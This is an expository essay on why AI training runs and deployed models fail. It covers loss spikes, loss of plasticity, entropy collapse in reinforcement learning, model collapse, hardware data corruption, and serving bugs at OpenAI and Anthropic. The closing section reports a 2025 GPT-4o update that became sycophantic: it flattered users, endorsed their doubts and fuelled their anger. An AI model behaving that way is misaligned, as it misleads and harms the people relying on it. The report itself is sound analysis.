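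Rounding error gave earlier warning in Chen and colleagues' small models. They calculated the output scores twice from the same inputs, once in bfloat16 and once in FP32, and found that the difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The gradient norm is a general symptom, whereas this difference tracks a quantity that the experiments had linked to the failure by varying it, so it should warn only of this kind of failure. A spike that starts in the attention layers may leave it unchanged, and its usefulness in a run of K2-Horizon's size has not been tested.

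Attention scores may give even earlier warning, since Zhang and colleagues measured them at step 1,000, when the first divergences were only beginning. Their thresholds held for models of several sizes. But the thresholds apply to a setting as a whole, so a score of 2,000 in a noisy run means that some runs like it will diverge, though this one may not. The thresholds also depend on when the scores are measured. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at 4,000 after 1,000 steps, whereas Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, who first described the effect of high learning rates in 2023, had put it at 10,000 after 2,000 steps.

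Another possible cause of divergence is a learning rate that is too large for the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is roughly λw²/2, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side than it started. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley. However, crossing this limit is not a reliable warning of divergence. When Farid measured the curvature of a small network during training, it was between 5 and 14 per cent above the limit in several directions, yet the run did not diverge. Real losses are not perfect parabolas, so the overshoot can carry the weights to a place where the curvature is lower.

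### Causes that remain in dispute

In 2024, *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* described the causes of loss spikes as "still under intense discussion". The causes are still debated, although researchers can now explain some kinds of spike quite well.

Adam's average v changes slowly, so when conditions change suddenly, Adam keeps dividing by an outdated number. *COPUS* reports spikes of this sort whenever the training software increases the batch size. The learning rate rises immediately with the batch size, but v still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too large until v catches up. The timing of these spikes is therefore predictable. *COPUS* also reports spikes when nobody had changed anything, and those are harder to explain.

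Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, propose that the shape of the data is responsible for training spikes. They trained two networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The ordinary small ups and downs of the two losses matched closely, but the spikes came at different steps. This is puzzling because one would expect the effects of random starting weights to cancel out in a very large network, just as the average of many dice is nearly always close to 3.5.

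Tian and Paquette argue that the cancelling fails if a few directions in the data carry most of the variation. They show this in a linear regression with 20,000 inputs, a model far simpler than a neural network. The size of input i shrinks as i^(−α), so its variance shrinks as i^(−2α). The largest input accounts for less than one per cent of the total variance when α = 0.3, and more than half when α = 0.9. As they raised the learning rate, the model with α = 0.3 went from smooth learning to divergence without any spikes, while the model with α = 0.9 spiked before it diverged. When α is 0.9, the average over many runs is still a smooth curve, but a single run can depart from it at random, however large the model.

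Tian and Paquette show that when a model trains on random batches, the loss can spike and recover even in linear regression, where it is a perfect parabola. This matters for the dispute because many researchers had thought that a parabola could not produce spikes. If the computer uses all the data at every step, the loss on a parabola either falls or diverges, and a spike that recovers requires a more complicated landscape. Tian and Paquette have not shown that large language models usually spike for this reason. In their main test on a real network, they provoked the spikes with a setting that makes Adam's v respond especially slowly, so the delay in Adam and the shape of the data may be two parts of one explanation. However, their simulation, started from a saved checkpoint of that network, correctly predicted that the loss was about to become spiky.

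The role of the learning rate is also unsettled. In K2-V2, whose learning rate fell gradually, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the smallest K2-Horizon model, whose learning rate also fell, 91 per cent of spikes came that early. In the other K2-Horizon runs, where the learning rate stayed at its peak, the share was between 43 and 67 per cent. The team hypothesises that the constant learning rate caused spikes to continue, but these models differed in other ways too.

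Explanations of this kind concern how often spikes happen, but an engineer in the middle of a run usually wants to know what caused a particular one. Near step 199,540, the cause might have been a lagging average in Adam, a bad combination of weights and text, or a hardware error that had silently put a wrong number into a checkpoint. K2-Horizon describes that stretch restart by restart but does not identify the cause.

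## Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that loses plasticity gets worse at learning anything new. Because it still runs normally, engineers can miss the problem more easily than a diverging run, which they usually notice quickly from the rising loss. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which new training erases what a network learned before.

Psychologists saw the effect in small networks around 2000, and *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it in modern ones. The researchers paired off the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. In each task the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next task, except those of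 the output layer, which the researchers reset. The pairs came in random order, so the tasks did not get harder and any steady decline in accuracy had to come from the network.

Accuracy often rose at first and then fell. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports accuracy of 89 per cent on an early task and 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Changing the architecture, step size or optimizer affected when the decline began, but accuracy fell severely for a wide range of choices.

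The decline can also happen when the task stays the same. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned by trial and error to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. It improved for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

### How a unit stops learning

Part of the explanation lies in single units. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. With one incoming number x, it computes

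h = max(0, wx + b)

where w and b are both learned. The gradient for w is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂h × x if wx + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, w is 0.5 and b is 0.2. The output is then between 0.2 and 0.7, and the unit learns normally. If one large correction moves b to −1, wx + b lies between −1 and −0.5 for every example. The unit's output and the gradients for w and b are then always zero, so gradient descent cannot change w or b. Researchers call such a unit dead. A dead unit deeper in the network may recover if the units that feed it change, but one in the first layer can recover only if the data change.

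Dohare and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with scrambled pixels and found that up to a quarter of its units were dead after 800 tasks. The average size of the weights also grew, which tends to slow gradient descent, and the effective rank of the layers fell. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's outputs vary in, so a hundred units that all rise and fall together count as roughly one.

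These symptoms explain only part of the decline. L2 regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, preserved much of the network's plasticity even though units kept dying and the effective rank kept falling. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, worsened the loss of plasticity but left all three measures about the same. *AltNet* (2025), a later paper on reinforcement learning, still describes the precise cause as unknown.

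Continual backpropagation, the remedy that worked best, did not depend on knowing the cause. It trains the network in the usual way but keeps replacing the least useful units. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The unit with the lowest score gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already computes. The outgoing weights can still grow, because the new unit's output is usually not zero and they therefore receive a gradient. The new unit's score starts at zero, so the program protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. With a replacement rate of 10⁻⁵ and a layer of 512 units, the program replaces 512 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.005 units per update, or only about one every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning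 for as long as the researchers ran the ImageNet tasks.

### Forecasting the loss of plasticity

Those networks were small by today's standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting token embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, switching after every 5 billion tokens. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

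Every model at first got better at learning Vietnamese and later got worse, or got worse from the start. The changes were small, but larger models began to decline later, and the researchers fitted a formula to the onset:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Jacob Springer and colleagues had found in 2025 that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion. Both results fit the formula, but they would also fit many others.

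If it does extend that far, developers already train past the limit, since the 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model was trained on 22 trillion tokens. Any damage need not show in the training loss, and may appear only when someone tries to teach the model something new.

Networks may lose the ability to learn even in ordinary training, which mixes its data and has no abrupt changes of task. Gradual change seems to slow the decline without preventing it. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found the problem less serious when tasks changed gradually. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, and these declined too, though one did so noticeably later than it had when the languages were rotated.

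No internal symptom reliably preceded the decline in the language models' ability to learn. In the model with 53 million weights, the average weight grew while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the one with 106 million, the average weight shrank for twelve rounds after the decline had begun. Some attention layers came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, before the decline in one model and after it in another.

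In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested how well such symptoms predict learning. They saved many checkpoints of small networks and checked how often each measure correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would learn more from its next training step (chance is 50%).

| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
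| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Effective rank | 69.8% | 85.8% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 34.6% |

They also proved that a network can have a high effective rank and learn nothing. For instance, there may be two inputs to which none of its units respond, even though the units respond differently to every other input. If the new task is to give the right answers for those two inputs, every gradient is zero.

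Their own measure, optimization readiness, multiplies the squared size of the gradient on the new task, relative to the loss, by the share of that gradient that is signal rather than noise from the choice of examples. Its scores are impressive, but computing it is close to taking the first training step and checking whether it helps. It needs labelled examples of the new task, and it ranks checkpoints that already exist. The formula fitted to language models predicts much further ahead, though nobody knows whether it holds for full-size models.

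### Reinforcement learning that runs out of alternatives

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely. An answer's advantage depends on how far its score is above or below the average.

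This training can stall because the model stops producing new kinds of answers. Researchers measure how varied its outputs still are by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. A model that chooses between two methods with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. If training rewards the common method and the probabilities move to 0.95 and 0.05, entropy falls to 0.20, whereas rewarding the rare method would have raised it. Training mostly rewards what the model already tends to do, so entropy usually falls. The rare method then appears in fewer answers and has fewer chances to be rewarded.

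Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights through 2,400 training steps. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in test results came in the first 200 steps. The test result R followed the entropy closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model with an entropy of 0.7 scores about 0.30. Entropy cannot go below zero, and exp(H) is 1 when H is zero, so the score cannot exceed b − a, which is 0.5 in this example.

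In this case the early sign did forecast the result. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants for one model family on the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200. Their predictions of the final scores were off by an average of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. They caution that the law may not be universal, because entropy had behaved differently in studies with other models or training data. The law also describes training that does nothing to preserve entropy. The team proposed two methods to preserve it, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain updates to the tokens that lower entropy most. On a model with 32 billion weights, the better method raised the average test score by 6.4 points, according to verl's *Recipe*, the methods' documentation.

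But low entropy does not by itself show that a model has failed, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found in a comparison of several training methods. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-weight model still solved 71 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77 per cent for the best method. The model trained with Clip-Cov, one of the remedies for falling entropy, fell from 60.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a properly marked final answer dropped from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. When nearly every answer fails, most score close to the average, so their advantages are close to zero and the model, much like a dead unit, gets almost no signal to learn from.

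The reward can also be misleading. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Reinforcement learning can also collapse because of the software. Developers generally use one program to write the answers and another to update the weights. Given the same weights and text, the two should compute identical probabilities, but they round differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the effect with an answer-writing program that matched the training program exactly. With ordinary software, a model with 30 billion weights reached 0.293 on competition mathematics, then fell to 0.067 after step 280. With the matching program, it reached 0.534. The researchers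 changed nothing else, so the mismatch must have caused the collapse.

The two programs' token probabilities differed very little on average, but a few tokens differed a great deal. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces collapses to sequences in which a single token had a probability above 0.4 in one program and about 0.01 in the other. Entropy rose sharply in those runs, so a monitor that checked only for falling entropy would have missed the collapses.

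A more common monitor, the distance between the updated model and the one that wrote the answers, also failed to detect the problem. In one of the mismatch experiments, this distance stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40. The training program had recomputed the old probabilities itself, so the monitor compared two sets of that program's probabilities and omitted those from the program that wrote the answers.

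Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found an earlier sign. Their models' answers suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 100, and the smaller model collapsed near step 300. A rule that starts halving the learning rate some time after this surge kept training stable in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Engineers can act on this forecast, but answers also grow longer when a model is learning to reason well, and tests on two models from one family cannot show how often the rule would give a false alarm.

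Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is a problem of optimization, because smaller updates suppressed it without any change to the arithmetic. The experiment with matching software seems to conflict with this, but both can be right if collapse requires both rounding differences and updates large enough to amplify them, since removing either would then prevent collapse.

### Training on a model's own output

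A decline can also pass from one model to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on text that the previous one had produced. Rare kinds of content disappeared, and the researchers judged the damage, which they named model collapse, irreversible. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse* reports that nearly all of the study's language models tended to repeat phrases.

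Rare content disappears first because a sample can miss it. If a phrase accounts for one in every thousand phrases a model writes, a sample of 1,000 phrases has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not including it. A successor trained only on that sample has no evidence that the phrase exists, and neither will any later model. Average quality may hardly change at this stage, so developers who want early warning should count rare content.

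In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) changed one condition. They added each new batch of generated data to the original data and all earlier batches instead of replacing the previous batch, and model collapse no longer occurred.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with a model that learns only an average. Suppose every batch has n numbers with variance σ², so the first estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/n. If each generation sees only the last one's output, it adds a fresh error of the same size, and after G generations the total is G × σ²/n. If the data accumulate, the new batch is only 1/G of the pile at generation G, and its error counts for 1/G² as much. The total is then

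(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies this limit for a wider range of models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. Much of the conflict is about definitions, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the meanings of the term. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether more data still reduces it. If one per cent of the numbers in the example came from a source whose average was wrong by 10, the estimate would stay wrong by 0.1 however many numbers anyone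 collected, so the error would neither grow without limit nor disappear.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but it also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse comes arbitrarily fast even with accumulation. To forecast a real model's decline from such results, developers would need to know how much of its training text other models had written, and web text is seldom labeled as human-written or model-written.

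## Faults in hardware and serving software

A model's output can get worse without any change to its weights. Processors do the calculations with those weights, while software sends each request to a server, picks tokens from the model's probabilities and keeps a record of the conversation. Any of these steps can go wrong. Because users see only the resulting text, a fault in a chip or server can make the model seem less intelligent or more forgetful. During training, a hardware fault can look like a failure to learn, as may have happened to K2-Horizon near step 199,540.

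### Processors that return wrong numbers

Silent data corruption happens when a processor computes a wrong result without reporting an error, and the program carries on with the wrong number. Memory chips usually store extra bits to detect and correct small errors, but these cannot help if the calculation was wrong. In data centres, the usual source is a defect in a single chip, which may cause errors only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

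*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes an early case at Facebook, now Meta. A defective processor miscalculated certain powers, sometimes returning a non-zero result when the answer was zero. Nothing in the machine's logs pointed to a problem. Engineers reduced the code that reproduced the error from 430,000 lines to 60.

The harm from a flipped bit depends on its position. If a fault flips the last bit of 0.5 in bfloat16, the number becomes about 0.504. If it flips the top bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in the matrix multiplications of a small model, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. The worst produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for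 an undefined result such as 0/0.

NaNs are easy to notice but rare. In tests covering 600 million corrupted GPU values, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that only about one per cent were NaN or infinite, so a program that checks only for those will miss most corrupted values.

Researchers usually have to inject such faults, but for *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 defective machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every calculation so that healthy machines gave identical results and any difference had to come from the defect.

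The errors in the gradients were small, at most 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss was almost identical on defective and healthy machines. The weights still drifted steadily apart, at similar rates on most defective machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the corruption only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the weights further apart.

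A defective machine can change the path training takes without making the resulting model worse. When the team fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one reading task, the loss spiked near the end of training on one defective machine, and its model scored zero, compared with 91 per cent for the healthy machine's model. The same defective machine produced normal models on two other tasks.

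A fault's immediate effect on the loss is also a poor guide to its lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models. Faults in most parts of the forward pass, the calculation that turns text into predictions, caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Faults in the vectors used to compute attention scores barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Altenbernd and colleagues had found that forward-pass faults did little lasting harm. The results may differ because Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time and measured against a much finer baseline. Both teams injected faults at high rates, so neither result shows how much damage to expect in an ordinary run.

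The best public evidence on actual failure rates comes from two of Meta's training logs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer log from a job on about 32,000 GPUs.

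| Cause of unplanned interruption | Llama 3, 419 in all | Newer job, 678 in all |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 61 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37, including other numerical errors |
| Unknown | no separate entry | 7 |

Silent data corruption accounts for few interruptions in either log, but it takes up a lot of engineers' time. Automatic tools handled most other failures, and people had to intervene significantly only three times during the 54 days of Llama 3 training. The newer job's 37 numerical failures often needed manual investigation. Engineers traced them all to seven machines, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

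In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the machine holding those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Salpekar and colleagues also describe a tool that runs the same short training job repeatedly on each machine, with the usual sources of variation switched off. A machine whose checkpoints do not match the others is probably defective.

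### When ChatGPT wrote gibberish

Faults that occur after training are more visible to the public. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported that ChatGPT began producing nonexistent words and incomplete sentences on 20 February 2024. ITPro covered the incident under the headline *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*.

A bug in the software that ran the model caused ChatGPT's unexpected responses. A language model represents tokens as numbers, and the software picks the next number at random according to the model's probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a recent optimization had made this step choose slightly wrong numbers. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated tokens, so a small error can produce a completely different word. OpenAI traced the bug to kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU,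 which gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations.

OpenAI marked the problem as identified seven minutes after its first public notice, and as resolved about seven and a half hours after that. "Identified" may have meant only that engineers knew where to look. The failure was easy to notice because anyone could see, without careful testing, that a page of invented words was wrong.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

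In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the complaints to three separate bugs.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Requests affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Worse answers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
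| Wrong server setting | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | Not published | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Not published | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how requests were spread across servers and unknowingly sent many more to the wrong ones. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports conflicted. The error peaked at 0.18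 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and affected fewer than one in 200,000 requests on Google's.

The wrong server setting affected only the machines in Anthropic's own service that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle.

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Engineers had first noticed the effects of the compiler bug in December 2024, when the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler had converted some later steps to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could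 then identify different tokens as the most probable, which caused the correct token to be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the approximate search that the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this search sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic replaced it with an exact search. The episode resembles the repairs to Minsky's Robin, where fixing one part changed the conditions for another, although here the faulty part performed a routine software task, finding the largest numbers in a set.

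Anthropic normally tests changes using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. None of these revealed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The damage must also have been hard to see because so few requests were affected. If the 0.8 per cent of requests that were misrouted had scored 20 points lower on a test, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a score near 80 per cent, chance typically moves the result by more than a point.

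Users began reporting problems in early August, before tests had detected them, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarks that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He quotes an early explanation in which Anthropic blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic did not announce that it had identified the root causes until 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began.

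Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not simply read the bad ones. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. Anthropic says that specific examples from users helped it separate the bugs. It has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

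### A coding agent that lost its own reasoning

Claude Code users complained again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The servers running the model were working correctly.

The strangest change deleted some of the agent's reasoning. Claude writes out its reasoning, and Claude Code normally sends this text back with each new request so that the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, engineers shipped a change to delete old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make those sessions cheaper to resume. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

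Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. It seemed forgetful to users because it was no longer receiving the deleted text. The constant deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which it does to save money. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, which seemed to be an unrelated problem.

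The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They later had two Claude models review the faulty change along with the surrounding code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

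The other two changes worked as designed. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users said they would rather wait, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. It had found no harm in weeks of testing. After complaints, engineers removed the program's instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the word limits on 20 April.

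Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and quoted one who appreciated the postmortem but did not trust it. Outsiders cannot check most of the postmortem because they have no access to the company's servers or internal tests. But the account is unflattering to Anthropic, which admits to one bad trade-off, one coding error and one inadequate test.

### Why these failures are hard to reproduce

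To find a bug, engineers usually try to make it happen again, but a language model server may give different answers to the same prompt even when it is working correctly. At temperatures above zero this is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random. At temperature zero the answer should always be the same, but in practice it often isn't.

The reason starts with how computers add. Because they round, the order of an addition can change the result. Take the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

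(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept.

The same question to a language model can lead to slightly different sums at busy and quiet times, and users cannot see how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, attributes this to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on how many requests there are. The article also shows that a common explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models in use. When He multiplied the same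 two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

Such differences are usually tiny, but at temperature zero they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. He asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City".

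He then rewrote the kernels so that they added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the model and the question stayed the same. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and the faster of two batch-independent versions took 42.

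Neither answer about Feynman was a malfunction. But an engineer who replays a customer's failed request will usually do so in a different batch, and may get a good answer. A bug that appears only at certain batch sizes, as Anthropic's search bug did, may then disappear. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* links garbled text, repetition and rare characters in coding tasks run on GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to large numbers of simultaneous requests.

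Checking for a fault can also keep it from appearing. The behavior of Anthropic's search bug depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. On one defective machine, Ma and colleagues found only rare errors over 4,000 steps when they checked every part of the calculation, but the gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. The closer checks kept the processors waiting, and the lighter load probably made the defect less likely to show.

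### How long the causes stayed unknown

The people running these systems were often puzzled, as predicted, but by ordinary things they had lost track of rather than by what the networks had learned. These included a routing rule, a compiler setting, a deletion that ran too often and a damaged chip. In most of these cases they found the cause within days or weeks, and any software or hardware engineer could follow the explanation. Most of these failures fit Turing's term "errors of functioning".

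These faults were harder to find in a language model than they would have been in a payroll program, which prints totals that somebody can check. A language model's answers vary anyway, and it can often work around a mistake, so a fault may show up only as a slightly higher rate of mediocre answers. Training can also change a model's behaviour, so engineers who receive complaints about mediocre answers cannot assume that the fault is in the servers.

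Published postmortems probably make causes look easier to find than they are, since companies have little reason to write one about a failure they never understood. The September 2025 postmortem does include one unconfirmed case, in which Anthropic suspected that the compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4, could not reproduce it there despite a long investigation, and rolled back the code anyway. Meta's logs are better evidence because they count every interruption. The newer log lists 7 of 678 interruptions as having unknown causes. Another 61 were communication timeouts, in which processors stopped responding to one another for reasons the log does not give. Meta had classified such timeouts as unknown causes in the Llama 3 log. If they are included, about a tenth of the interruptions in the newer log had no identified cause.

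## Trained models and agents whose behaviour breaks down

When ChatGPT wrote gibberish in February 2024, OpenAI's engineers repaired the software that ran the model without changing the model's weights. When ChatGPT misbehaved again in April 2025, the servers were correctly running the model OpenAI had meant to release, but the fault was in what that model had learned.

### An update that flattered its users

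On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as noticeably more sycophantic than the old version. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

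Such updates use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

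A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while two new signals each score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If OpenAI adds one new signal with a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.74. If it adds both, with a fifth each, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.74.

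OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Neither result was much evidence against sycophancy, because no evaluation in the release process measured it, and a trial that counts users' approval will tend to favour a model that training has pushed towards winning approval. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

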